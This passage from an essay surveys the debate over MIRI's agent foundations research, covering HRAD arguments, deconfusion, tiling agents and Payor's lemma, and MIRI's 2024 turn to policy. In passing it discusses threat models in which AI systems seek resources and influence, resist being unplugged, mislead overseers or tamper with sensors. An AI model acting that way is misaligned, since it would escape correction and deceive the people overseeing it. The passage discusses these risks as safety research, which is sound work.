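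On the lack of a precedent, Soares agreed that AIXI had had little influence. He said this was because it combined ideas the field already used, which added little for anyone who knew them. He offered Shannon, Turing and Bayes as better precedents. Machine learning researchers often justify a method by relating it to Bayesian reasoning, and he expected a good theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty to be similarly useful. He couldn't tell whether he and Dewey disagreed about this or had misunderstood each other.

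Issa Rice, who later sorted the arguments for HRAD, suggested in *Something like realism about rationality*, a page of notes on his wiki, that MIRI may have wanted HRAD only to help designers as much as Bayesian justifications do, while sceptics expected a theory precise enough to specify an AI. MIRI's standard is easier to meet. But researchers have built a great deal of machine learning with only loose Bayesian justifications, so it's harder to see why catastrophe would be very likely without HRAD, which is what Dewey understood Soares and Yudkowsky to believe.

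### Reasoning that designers don't understand

Jessica Taylor, one of the MIRI researchers behind the paper on delayed answers, gave a more specific argument. She distinguished between top-level reasoning, which an AI system does in a way its designers understand, and subsystem reasoning, which the top level produces and which designers by default don't understand. She gave four examples:

| System | Top-level reasoning | Subsystem reasoning |
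| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program | Searching through possible moves, learning from games against itself | Whatever its neural network does to pick promising moves |
| Deep Q-learning, a method for learning video games | The learning rule, some random exploration | Whatever the network does to predict the future score |
| Solomonoff's ideal predictor | Keeping the hypotheses that predict best | The thinking of any reasoners that exist inside those hypotheses |
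| Selective breeding of game-playing programs | Combining the programs with the highest scores | However the winning programs choose their moves |

The third example is strange because Solomonoff's predictor considers every possible program as a hypothesis, and some of those programs simulate intelligent beings.

Taylor then described MIRI's main worry. The first AI systems that can change the world decisively will be good at choosing actions by predicting their consequences. If AI develops in the usual way, designers won't have built that ability into the top level, so it will arise in a subsystem, probably with a more or less random goal. A very capable system with such a goal would be a catastrophe. HRAD was an attempt to find a simple core of good reasoning that designers could put at the top level, though they would still have to give it the right goal.

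She listed three other options. People could do the planning themselves and use limited AI systems as tools. They could hope that understandable methods, such as AlphaGo's search, stay more powerful than whatever the subsystems do. Or, as Christiano proposed, they could find ways to align a system whose best reasoning happens in a part they don't understand.

This is a better argument for HRAD than the one Dewey reconstructed, because it applies to neural networks and doesn't depend on proofs, Löb's theorem or rare mistakes. Large language models fit its middle steps well, since their developers understand the training procedure but can explain only small parts of how the trained network reaches its answers. That fact also counts against HRAD as a remedy, because a theory of top-level reasoning does little to help people who keep training networks.

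Soares did not think developers would need the theory to build capable AI. He said he would be less worried if they did, because nobody could then build a dangerous system without understanding it. He expected that people who understood good reasoning would be better able to build systems that reasoned well in ways others could see. So commercial pressure gave developers no reason to wait for the theory, and MIRI had to hope they would choose to use it.

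Taylor also pointed out that nobody had made a clear case for decision theory and MIRI's other topics as the right way to study good reasoning. One could instead think about how to train systems that learn a model of the world and plan with it. She thought MIRI's focus rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to defend explicitly. Someone can therefore accept her whole argument and still suspect that MIRI chose its problems because mathematicians could work on them.

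### Deconfusion

Nate Soares (2018) named MIRI's aim "deconfusion" in *2018 update our new research directions*, published that November. The term means making it possible to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". As a ten-year-old, Soares wondered how infinity plus 8 could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By the age of twenty he could think about infinity clearly, because he could learn the better concepts that Georg Cantor and others had worked out.

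Soares wrote that MIRI worked on its mathematical problems to remove confusion about ideas such as "optimisation" and "alignment", so that future developers could see the problem clearly, rather than to find solutions that would directly show how to build a safe AI. He didn't expect machine learning researchers to use logical induction. He was excited by it because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, and now somebody could. He quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who wrote that without the idea of deconfusion MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

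He also said he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem while working mainly on something else, and that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually". The problem had been the centre of MIRI's research in 2013, and its solution was now an example of how different lines of work connected in useful ways.

The new lines of work involved writing software to test ideas and looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of training neural networks by many small corrections. MIRI would not publish the details. It had decided to keep most of its new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them, partly because it couldn't predict which would also help people build more capable AI. Soares gave interval arithmetic as an example of a discovery that makes computers more reliable but never faster. It calculates with upper and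 lower bounds so that rounding errors can't go unnoticed. His other example was probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a picture but was central to the discovery of methods that can. MIRI didn't know which of the two its own work would resemble. Its researchers also reported that they thought more freely when they knew nobody outside would see their ideas.

Deconfusion answers the charge of irrelevance as Beckstead and Steinhardt had pressed it. It doesn't depend on real systems running into the Löbian obstacle, so showing that they won't is no objection to it. It is also hard to accuse Soares of forgetting the original question, since his update is largely about how hard that question is to state.

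But researchers can become less confused about the wrong subject. Logical induction removed some confusion about probability and mathematics, but the old dispute remained over whether that confusion stood in the way of safe AI. Soares compared MIRI's unfinished ideas to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, whose hundreds of pages on electricity and magnetism Maxwell later reduced to a few equations. But Faraday experimented on actual magnets and wires, so he could be sure that his intuitions were about electromagnetism, whereas MIRI's researchers were studying idealised agents and could not be sure that theirs were about AI.

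Soares's best example concerns AI itself. In 1998, serious people answered worries about AI by saying that the economy was already superintelligent, or that we could just unplug the machine. By 2018, a teenager could learn what was wrong with these replies from *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. This improvement is easy to see, but it came mostly from careful argument in ordinary language. It is therefore better evidence for the value of deconfusion than for pursuing it through mathematics about ideal agents.

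The new aim was therefore harder to test than the old one. Soares accepted that, for the moment, outsiders would have to judge progress mostly from abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations. Because the results were private, outsiders often couldn't examine those arguments either. He considered it a substantial drawback of secrecy that MIRI would find it harder to show donors the work was worth supporting, and MIRI accepted that drawback. A critic who suspected that the research was a search under the streetlight had lost most of the ways to find out, though none of this shows that the suspicion was right.

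### Momentum or fitness

Two months before that update, Richard Ngo, who was sceptical of agent foundations, tried to explain where his doubts came from. He called the outlook he disagreed with "realism about rationality" and described it by comparing momentum with biological fitness. Physicists can define momentum with precise equations and prove things about it. Fitness, roughly how well an organism is suited to leave descendants, is just as central to biology. But no biologist can write a simple equation for an animal's fitness in terms of its basic traits, because fitness depends on the whole animal and its environment.

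Realists about rationality, in Ngo's sense, expect that intelligence can be formalised, as momentum can. They find it natural to think that there is an ideal decision theory, or that there is one correct degree of belief given some evidence, even for a reasoner with limited computing power. A friend once told Ngo that accepting a contradiction in one's moral views was like accepting as an axiom that 51 is prime. Ngo thought moral preferences were more like tastes in food. He expected intelligence to be hard to formalise because it is messy wherever it exists, in people, animals and neural networks.

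If he was right, MIRI's problems being easy to state counts against them, because a problem about reasoning that mathematicians can state exactly would probably be about something simpler than real intelligence.

Demski replied that he didn't believe in one true rationality or one true decision theory. He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused even after giving up that belief, and because AI safety seemed fairly hopeless to him while people were so confused. In a longer reply in 2020, he placed his view closer to fitness than to momentum. Biologists benefit from the theory of evolution without an equation for each animal's fitness, he wrote, and MIRI was looking for the corresponding theory of agents.

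Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, argued that a messy object can still have a simple theory. Just as a general theory of planets is simpler than a full description of the Earth, a theory of intelligence could be much simpler than a description of a brain. She noted that people built engines before they had thermodynamics, so the success of trial and error in deep learning doesn't show there is no theory to find.

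Ngo answered that a general theory of evolution yields conclusions such as "species evolve faster when there are predators". The corresponding conclusion about AI might be that agents with more computing power do better in new situations, which is true but doesn't help with safety. Kosoy thought Ngo had chosen the wrong comparison. Changing an existing bird is difficult because birds are complicated and badly designed, but somebody building a birdlike machine from scratch might well need a general theory.

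Another commenter doubted that the best methods would be simple enough for such a theory. The ordinary way to multiply two square tables of numbers, each with n rows, takes about n³ steps. A more complicated method takes about n^2.8 steps, and a far more complicated one takes about n^2.4. For tables with 1,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, these methods take about 1 billion, 250 million and 16 million steps. If intelligence is similar, a simple theory would describe a slow reasoner, while more capable reasoners would use many special tricks.

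### How far a rough theory reaches

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replaced the question of how real rationality is with an engineering question about how precise a theory must be to build on. People build complicated things in layers. A programmer can write "x + y" without thinking about the circuits that do the addition, because the layers underneath almost never fail. Trying to explain a search engine directly in terms of logic gates would fail. Shah thought that only very precise theories can support several layers. A rough theory can support one, as when doctors conclude from evolution that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria, but errors accumulate if people build further conclusions on that one.

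MIRI's theories would have to influence machine learning, which would then have to produce a safe advanced AI. Shah counted this as at least two layers and expected that MIRI's theories would always be too rough to support them. He was more hopeful about rough ideas that directly concern AI systems, such as why unplugging a dangerous AI may not work, because those ideas have to support only one layer.

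Demski replied that a convincing safety argument doesn't require a theory that predicts everything accurately. In computer security, a good argument depends on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, and designers don't need an exact model of the attacker. Shah answered that those assumptions have to be about the system people actually build, and that a rough theory of rationality gives little confidence about a system so far from the theory.

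Another participant pointed out that computers work even though some transistors fail, because engineers allow for failures in the next layer up. A commenter on Rice's later summary of the debate argued similarly that economists know their model of perfectly rational buyers is wrong but can estimate roughly how wrong, which they can't do for some realistic models of human behaviour. On this view, people can build further layers on an inaccurate theory if they know the size of its error.

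By that standard logical induction does badly, because nobody can compute how long a logical inductor takes to become reliable. Ngo made a similar point when he restated his position. He now thought that MIRI was trying to learn what intelligence is, and he didn't object to that aim, but he doubted that studying perfect reasoners would achieve it. He compared a perfect reasoner to a perfectly fit animal, an idea that makes no sense even to someone who understands evolution. Demski partly agreed that agent foundations may have put too much emphasis on the ideal case. But he objected to including logical induction in this criticism, because it was meant to describe reasoners with limited computing power.

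That reply is fair about the purpose, but the length of the wait is still unknown. Some years after his original essay, Ngo wrote that his position had shifted dramatically and was now very close to the realism he had criticised. His reversal shows that the question was still open for a well-informed sceptic, but it is little evidence that MIRI chose the right problems, since a realist may also think them badly chosen.

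### Four cases for the research

People on the two sides were often arguing about different claims. Rice collected these claims in 2020, and Rice and Manheim's *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (2022) distinguished four cases for highly reliable agent designs (HRAD). They didn't try to settle the debate or say how to detect a failure, so the tests suggested here are additions to their scheme.

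The **incidental utility** case for HRAD is that it teaches us something useful about AI safety, whether or not it is the best research to do. Wei Dai thought that work on decision theory helps people understand how an AI with a flawed way of making decisions could fail, though he had stopped doing it himself, partly for fear that it would speed up AI. Because the claim is modest, the only objection that applies is that the effort would be better spent elsewhere. Evidence for that objection would be that people who study actual systems keep finding the same kinds of failure sooner and with less effort, and never recognise one because an HRAD paper had described it.

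The deconfusion argument for HRAD is that researchers will fail to align advanced AI unless they become less confused about agents, and that HRAD is the way to do this even if it never produces an exact theory. Yudkowsky, Soares and Demski have all argued along these lines. Rice and Manheim report Ngo's objection that machine learning and cognitive psychology can reduce confusion too. One could test the argument by giving developers a real design question, such as how to keep an AI from misleading its overseers, and comparing the answers of those who know the HRAD results with those of equally able people who don't. If the HRAD results made people clearer only about the agents defined in HRAD papers, the streetlight objection would be correct.

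**Precise specification.** On this view, HRAD will produce a theory exact enough for people to build an agent they understand from the ground up. Demski expects this to be possible eventually, but has not said that he is working towards it. Some critics deny that such a theory exists, and others, such as Dewey, deny that designers could use it. Kosoy described a middle course in which designers have an impractical method that is proven safe and a practical method that resembles it. For example, ordinary Q-learning is proven to eventually find the best behaviour. Deep Q-learning, which imitates it, has no such proof but works on much harder problems. Similarly, one could build small agents that imitate an HRAD theory and see whether they avoid failures that other agents of similar ability show. If they repeatedly show the same failures, the theory's good properties hold only in the ideal case.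 If the theory works but arrives after developers have built advanced AI by other means, it is too late, but the streetlight objection doesn't apply.

**Prediction.** This case for HRAD is that it will produce a theory that predicts roughly what any agent will do, including a neural network that nobody designed by hand. This requires much more than the previous case, which needs only one agent that people understand. Kosoy thought it too ambitious because no method can analyse every possible program, so researchers would have to restrict the kinds of agent they study. Wentworth has said that he is working towards such a theory, and he compares it to statistical mechanics, which predicts the behaviour of a gas without tracking every particle. This case is the easiest to test, since researchers can already check whether a theory predicts a trained network's behaviour in new situations better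 than simple extrapolation from its past behaviour does. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made this case, although some critics appeared to be arguing against it.

The last three cases all conclude that HRAD is the most important technical research on AI safety. Rice and Manheim show that each also needs the premise that safety research on machine learning is unlikely to succeed. Demski openly relied on this premise. He and Shah both doubted that a better understanding of rationality would arrive in time to affect real AI systems, but Demski was so pessimistic about managing without it that he worked on the assumption that it would arrive in time. His pessimism is a reason to try something other than machine learning safety, but it would apply equally to any other long shot, so it doesn't explain why anyone should choose HRAD in particular.

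## 2020 to 2026: MIRI changes course and both sides make the charge

In December 2020 Soares reported that the private research MIRI had begun in 2017, on ways to build AI without gradient descent, had "largely failed". In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) he explained that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. He was more confident that it had moved too slowly. He wrote that alignment researchers were working to a deadline and should abandon a sufficiently slow project for one with a real chance of shaping the first very capable systems.

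Some readers concluded that MIRI had abandoned agent foundations, but a staff member corrected them, saying that work had continued alongside the private research. MIRI named two theories as its most interesting public work of the year. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames drop the assumption that an agent and its environment are separate and joined by a fixed channel, and instead derive the boundary from how someone divides up a situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Kosoy and Alex Appel, is for a reasoner whose hypotheses may not include the truth. The reasoner uses a set of probability distributions and judges each action by its worst expected result under any of them. If it knows only that between 30 and 60 of the 100 balls in an urn are red, it will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a red ball is drawn.

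MIRI's larger change came in 2023. Its leaders thought people were very unlikely to solve alignment in time. Some of its staff had found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected, and politicians and the public were more willing to listen to warnings about extinction than anyone at MIRI had foreseen. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described its new top priority as public communication and policy change, in the hope that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time.

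MIRI (2024) announced in June that its agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had grown "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's leaders had considered redirecting the team's research or handling the finances of an independent group, but decided that a separation made the most sense. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated the team, that he had been out of a job for over a month, and that readers could pay for his research through monthly subscriptions. A new organisation, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI members but received only relatively small amounts.

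### Too little time or the wrong problems

MIRI said it parted with the team because time was too short. Its critics had alleged a different failing since 2013, as researchers can work on the right problem and still finish too late. One way to separate the two explanations is to ask what MIRI would want researchers to do with more time, which it was now asking governments to provide.

In the discussion under MIRI's announcement, a commenter argued that the benefit of a pause is that people can use it to do something in particular, and asked why MIRI would not support research on problems that somebody eventually has to solve. Rob Bensinger replied for MIRI that its leaders didn't have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he personally thought the world was better for the field's existence. He added that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and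 was open to projects that would pay off only after a pause.

His answer suggests that time was not the whole explanation. If MIRI's leaders had thought that agent foundations was the right research and needed only more time, they would have had some reason to keep it ready for the pause they were seeking. But they may also have thought a pause was unlikely, which would make research that needs one worth much less today. Soares and Yudkowsky had another reason, unrelated to time or the choice of problems. They had come to believe that people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting technical alignment.

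Running out of time can also mean that the original choice was a mistake, because people should consider how long a line of research will take before starting it. Open Philanthropy's advisers had warned in 2016 that MIRI's agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. In 2013 someone replying for MIRI had estimated that strongly self-modifying systems were at least 15 years away, which would have given the research until at least 2028. MIRI gave up on its team in 2024, so either its leaders had come to expect such systems sooner or the research had gone more slowly than they hoped.

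Demski thought secrecy had slowed MIRI down a good deal because secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets, though some of his colleagues disagreed. MIRI's researchers had always had the idea that something would happen if they came up with a good enough result, but it was never clear to him what. If he was right, part of the failure came from how MIRI worked and would have affected any problem it chose.

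Not everyone at MIRI regards agent foundations as a disappointment. In a discussion of the 2025 fundraiser, one employee, who stressed that this was a personal opinion, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. The employee thought a later research push in 2020 and 2021 had also been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The defence of the team fits MIRI's account of its aim as deconfusion, but it answers the charge of irrelevance only if the people having those discussions go on to build something differently.

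### Wentworth's postmortem

In December 2024 Wentworth used the streetlight joke against the rest of the field in *The Field of AI Alignment*. His invented researchers, Alice and Bob, work on real topics. Alice, who gives up on a hard problem, works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it knows even when something has tampered with the cameras and other sensors people would use to check. Bob, who keeps going on an easy problem, works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on any probable bottleneck, meaning a problem that people must solve to survive advanced AI. Wentworth, a theorist, was accusing people who worked on real systems of avoiding the hard problems, after the critics of 2013 had accused mathematicians of avoiding real systems.

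Besides career effects and the habit of flinching from hard problems, he described how AI companies select ideas. An imaginary chief executive named Sam wants to win the race to advanced AI but needs a safety strategy. He consults Eliezer, whose view implies that racing is incompatible with safety, and Paul, whose view might, on a loose reading, permit it. Sam adopts Paul's view, and the version that spreads through his company is more favourable to racing than Paul's own. Sam may be sincere, but the process favours convenient theories, as funding favours quick results.

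Wentworth mostly blamed recruitment. Many newcomers arrive through university clubs of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He considers them typical science and engineering students who lack the technical knowledge to see where to begin on the core problems, so they work on something easier. He would recruit people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist, whatever their degrees, and have them form a community largely separate from the existing one. He had met such people at ILIAD, a conference on the theory of alignment.

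In reply, one commenter doubted that people flinch, since researchers who point out a new difficulty usually win respect for it. Another thought Wentworth was much too confident that debate was a dead end. This commenter accepted that theoretical objections can sometimes rule out a whole class of solutions, but said nobody had proved anything like that about debate, and suspected that people often decide trial and error can't work after the first difficulty. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped organise ILIAD, disliked seeing it drawn into what he called a culture war. He thought research on debate was vitally important and blanket dismissals were silly.

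Leo Gao sympathized with the charge but did not accept that the whole field had gone astray. He recalled that language specialists had once dismissed neural networks for learning surface patterns without real understanding, a view that became harder to defend as the networks improved. He added that popularity had been a poor guide in that field, since many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and hardly anyone noticed the first paper on how performance grows with scale. This history is a reason not to judge research by how shallow it looks, but it has the same weakness as Aaronson's list of successful replacements, because people remember the shallow-looking methods that worked and forget the ones that failed.

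Another commenter was half tempted, some days, to turn the joke around and call all the theoretical work "streetlighting", because its mathematics gives an unjustified appearance of rigour to claims about the real world that rest on toy models. The commenter suggested that physicists make progress on hard problems partly because they can check their theories against experiments, and cited string theory as an example of what happens when they can't. The commenter admitted that the passage was confrontational and somewhat unfair.

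A well-informed criticism of MIRI came from a commenter, apparently Vanessa Kosoy, who agreed with much of Wentworth's essay. The commenter ran a mathematical research programme, had been on MIRI's payroll, and had not felt comfortable speaking out earlier, although MIRI had never applied any pressure. The commenter credited MIRI with pioneering agent foundations and thought its broad aims essential to any serious attempt at alignment, but said it had suffered from being something of an echo chamber, its founders' biases, poor organisation, and hubris that led it to neglect earlier research. The commenter also said MIRI had been "looking for nails instead of looking for hammers", which seems to mean that its researchers started with tools they liked and looked for problems to suit them. Steinhardt had said something similar in 2013, but he was an outsider who doubted the whole direction.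 This commenter wanted more of the research, and thought MIRI had done harm by giving up, because people concluded that every approach of that kind must be hopeless.

### Whose problems are the easy ones

Each side could now compare the other to the drunk man searching under the streetlight, so it would help to have a way to tell who is right without assuming the answer.

How easy a problem is doesn't settle whether the objection applies, because the same problem can be easy for one person and hard for another. Wentworth recommends physicists because they see ways to make progress where others see none, so they too would be working where they have light. *Look Under the Light Post*, a LessWrong post by a user called gworley, argues that this can be a good thing. Each person's knowledge and interests light a different area, and when nobody knows where the keys are, the best plan may be for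 everyone to search their own area and tell the others if they find something. The post adds that people should choose problems they believe to be relevant and neglected, so someone still has to judge relevance.

Counting who gives up doesn't help either. Wentworth's model predicts that people facing a hard problem will give up, and MIRI did stop its private research in 2020 and part with its theorists in 2024. But people also give up when their approach is wrong, and Soares himself couldn't say which was the reason at MIRI.

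In answer to Gao, Wentworth proposed a better criterion, which was whether the work would still matter once researchers had solved the rest of the problem and things had changed in ways nobody can yet predict. Gao replied that one often can't tell in advance. When GPT-2 wrote a fluent article about unicorns, it was unclear whether this was a first step towards general intelligence or a soon-forgotten amusement. He thought the same was true of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Wentworth agreed that interpretability might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. His complaint about interpretability was therefore the one MIRI made about its own theorists' work, that it would come too late.

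The commenter who had criticised MIRI offered the most even-handed standard, which requires both mathematical theory and experiments designed to test the theorists' hypotheses. The commenter considered both more or less necessary but not sufficient. The standard excludes theorists who run no experiments as well as experimenters who test no theory.

Forecasts might help more. Before a more capable generation of AI systems appears, each side could write down which failures it expects and which of its present results should still hold, and later check its predictions. This would reward people for being right about AI whether or not their problems were hard. The test would not be wholly neutral, because it would favour those who study existing systems, whose claims are the easiest to check. It also couldn't test predictions about failures that appear only in systems too capable for anyone to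 correct, which are the failures MIRI worries about most.

### Whether agent foundations needs experiments

In August 2025 Alex Altair explained in *Agent foundations* why experiments were of so little use to him. Physicists observe something and look for the laws behind it. With AI, he argued, people already know the laws, which are the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and need to work out what follows from them. For example, they need to work out what fraction of powerful AI systems would seek resources and influence as a means to whatever else they want. Nobody can run experiments on very powerful agents, because none exist yet and building one could be fatal. He compared his work to the theory of computation, whose founders didn't have to keep checking against the physical world once they had the right definition.

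His most persistent critic was the same person who had turned the streetlight joke back on Wentworth. The critic objected that researchers can already study agents, since people are generally intelligent and somewhat agentic, and anyone can run cheap experiments on today's AI models. The critic saw little reason to expect a theory of agents that explains neither to fit the first powerful AI, which Soares himself expects to be a mess of tangled parts. The critic also thought the theory of computation a misleading precedent, since most ideas that people have tried to formalise have not turned out so neat, and added that people hear about the pure mathematics that later proved useful but not about the far larger amount that never did.

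Another commenter, aysja, answered with a list of ideas that came largely from thought, including Galileo's account of velocity, Einstein's of simultaneity and Turing's of computation. Aysja added that most experiments also lead nowhere, so dismissing a whole approach for its failure rate is misguided, and that a few successes may be worth a great deal. The critic replied that scientists had refined those ideas by testing them, and that experiments are useful because they eliminate mistakes.

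Altair believed that Turing had worked out his theory to build better computers, but two readers recalled that he was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert, and that the machines came later. Altair conceded that he wasn't confident. If the readers are right, Turing's example shows that abstract work can turn out to be useful, but not that people can set out to solve an engineering problem through abstract work and succeed, as agent foundations needs them to.

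Altair also clarified that when he wrote that experiments seemed irrelevant, he meant that he had no reason to run code at this stage. He worried constantly about whether his assumptions matched reality, and he intended to apply his theory once he had one that made strong claims. He had been working on it for a little over three years and would not be surprised if it took several more.

Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory, a proposed theory of fundamental physics whose critics accuse its researchers of choosing subjects that experiments can't reach. He thought that agent foundations made no testable predictions about current or near-future systems, and that its persistent failure to do so was a reason to doubt its relevance. Altair replied that he was trying to build a theory that would make such predictions. This answers the accusation that he had deliberately avoided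 tests, but not Showell's point, which was about what the field had produced.

Only Cole Wyeth offered a prediction. He had expected language models, without extra training, to be reasonably good at predicting sequences generated by random programs, as in Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, and apparently they are. He also cited a report by Peter Bloem that training a model on a similar task first makes it better at predicting ordinary text, but acknowledged that the connection was very loose.

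In 2017 Dewey had said that his estimate of HRAD's value was most likely to rise if a complete theory of reasoning were applied to existing systems. This work is a small example, and Bloem's result is the more useful part because engineers might be able to act on it. Wyeth's own prediction is harder to weigh, because any good general predictor should do fairly well on such sequences, and someone who had never heard of Solomonoff might have expected the same. It also does not address Dewey's other doubt, that describing a network as an approximation of Solomonoff's method may not help anyone tell when the network will fail.

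Mateusz Bagiński suggested that the theory of agents might resemble the study of complex systems more than computation or physics. Researchers who study complex systems can prove some things but must simulate or observe others, and they often learn what to explain from a surprising observation. His example was Kleiber's law, by which an animal 10,000 times as heavy as another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Geoffrey West and colleagues later derived the law from the geometry of the networks that carry supplies around the body. They knew what their mathematics had to produce because biologists had already measured the relationship. Nobody has yet found an equally clean regularity in the behaviour of agents for a theory to explain.

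### Tiling without Löb's theorem

When Demski left MIRI, he described his main programme as tiling agents, the subject of the 2013 draft. He wrote in *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), which advertised a project for newcomers, that he knew of nobody else from the earlier work still pursuing it. A set of properties tiles if, whenever a builder and its successor both have them, no change the builder chooses to make will remove them. This covers an AI that rewrites itself, but Demski had widened the question to include when people can justifiably trust an AI and whether an AI would leave people free to make their own decisions.

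One reader asked how much the Löbian obstacle still mattered. Demski answered, "I have lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling". He thought results about probabilities could be strong enough, with less suspicious-looking solutions. He thought it was better to prove safety properties of a whole system, show that they tile under reasonable assumptions, and check what happens when the assumptions are slightly false than to try to prove that every action is safe. The person who had kept tiling research going thus agreed with the critics of 2013 that the version about proofs was a poor way to approach the problem, but not that the problem had gone away.

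His reason is that tiling rules out many decision theories that have nothing to do with proofs. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average (half of $10,000 minus half of $100). After seeing tails, an agent that considers only its present situation refuses, since paying would only lose it $100. If such an agent could rewrite itself before the toss, it would make itself pay, so its way of deciding does not tile. Updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal, judges each choice by the agent's original beliefs, so it pays.

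Demski and two colleagues, Hsia and Rapoport, proved a theorem about agents of this kind. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of unsigned notes, the theorem shows that an agent using the first version of updateless decision theory never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its starting beliefs are coherent and it is logically omniscient. If the agent's own policy is already the best one by its original beliefs, no replacement can look better by those beliefs. Much of the difficulty is in establishing that the policy is the best one. The first version of the theory chooses each action separately, so one has to assume that the separate choices add up to the best overall policy, which seems to be what the notes mean by "faith in joint argmax". Logical omniscience, which means knowing every consequence of what one knows, removes the difficulty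 that made self-trust interesting, since an omniscient builder could work out everything its successor will do.

The notes claim to weaken both assumptions. They replace omniscience with a single condition on a reasoner like a logical inductor. They also let the agent's separate choices fall short of the best policy, as long as the average shortfall shrinks to zero over many rounds. This allows large failures to continue indefinitely. If the shortfall is 1 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 in every other round, the average is about 1% after 1,024 rounds and continues toward zero. This is a good guarantee for an agent that can recover from mistakes, but it wouldn't satisfy Yudkowsky, who wanted proofs because a single bad self-modification could be irreversible. The notes have apparently not been reviewed, so their claim to weaken the assumptions still needs checking.

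Taylor, Christiano and Fallenstein had earlier shown how a probabilistic agent could form hypotheses about agents like itself, using reflective oracles, imaginary devices that let a computation look ahead to the output of any other computation, including itself. Demski noted that it is easy to trust someone if you can foresee their every action, but that such foresight is not at all realistic. He also hoped to improve a limited tiling theorem for agents that decide by logical induction. He could imagine researchers solving that whole area without learning much about how people can trust an AI, because the theorems concern agents whose values someone has specified exactly.

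His more recent project is about that kind of trust. In MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page for applicants to a training programme in AI safety research, one logical inductor represents the progress of human science and philosophy and another represents the progress of AI, and the question is when the first should trust the second. The self-trust theorem of 2016 doesn't answer this, because it is about an inductor's own later prices. Two inductors that see the same proofs will eventually agree about everything those proofs settle, but they can disagree for ever about the rest. According to MATS, Demski hopes this research will eventually yield advice for engineers who work on language models. In the meantime he is trying to guess that advice, so that people can test it sooner.

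Some logical work has continued. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) takes up a program that accepts only successors it can prove safe. Such a program can't prove itself safe, but a small change to its rule restores its trust in itself. Demski, for his part, still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, though he hopes to replace Löb's theorem with a result known as Payor's Lemma:

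> If T proves "if □(if □P, then P), then P", then T proves P.

The proof is shorter than Löb's and needs no self-referring sentence.

1. T proves "if P, then (if □P, then P)", because a conditional with a true second half is true.
2. So T proves "if □P, then □(if □P, then P)".
3. Chaining this to the assumption, T proves "if □P, then P".
4. So T proves □(if □P, then P).
5. By the assumption again, T proves P.

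The box has to satisfy only two conditions. If T proves A, then T must prove □A, and if T proves that A implies B, then T must prove that □A implies □B. Both can hold when the box means "I am more than 95% sure", because a statement is at least as probable as any statement that implies it. Löb's own argument fails when the box has that meaning, and it also fails for logical inductors.

Suppose two programs with the same beliefs each cooperate if they are more than 95% sure of this statement: "If I am more than 95% sure of mutual cooperation, it will happen." By the lemma, both cooperate. But against an opponent that always defects, a program that knows its own beliefs is certain that it is not 95% sure of mutual cooperation. The statement is then true because its first half is false, so the program cooperates and loses. A program that relies on proofs avoids this because, to cooperate, it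 would have to prove that it will never prove a falsehood, and Gödel's second theorem prevents that. This limit on formal proof protects the agent, so anyone who replaces proof with probability has to protect it in some other way.

### Successors that AI systems help to build

AI systems now help people build the next generation of AI systems, so whether a builder can trust a successor more capable than itself is no longer only a theoretical question. In practice, people vet the successor. MIRI noted that at the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable unless they reduced them. A company that follows such a framework tests what a new model can do, compares the results with its thresholds and decides whether to go on. This procedure doesn't require an AI to prove anything about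 a successor, so formal self-trust seems to play no part in it.

The procedure also resembles Christiano's picture more than Yudkowsky's. Companies vet a few large steps a year, which is nearer to Christiano's tens of changes than to a billion, though their AI systems also help to make many smaller changes between models. Yudkowsky's objection that good behaviour in tests may not carry over to the real world still applies, and if AI systems help to write the evaluations, the evidence depends partly on the systems being judged. This raises the question of when people should trust an AI, which Demski's two inductors are meant to represent and which doesn't depend on the Löbian obstacle.

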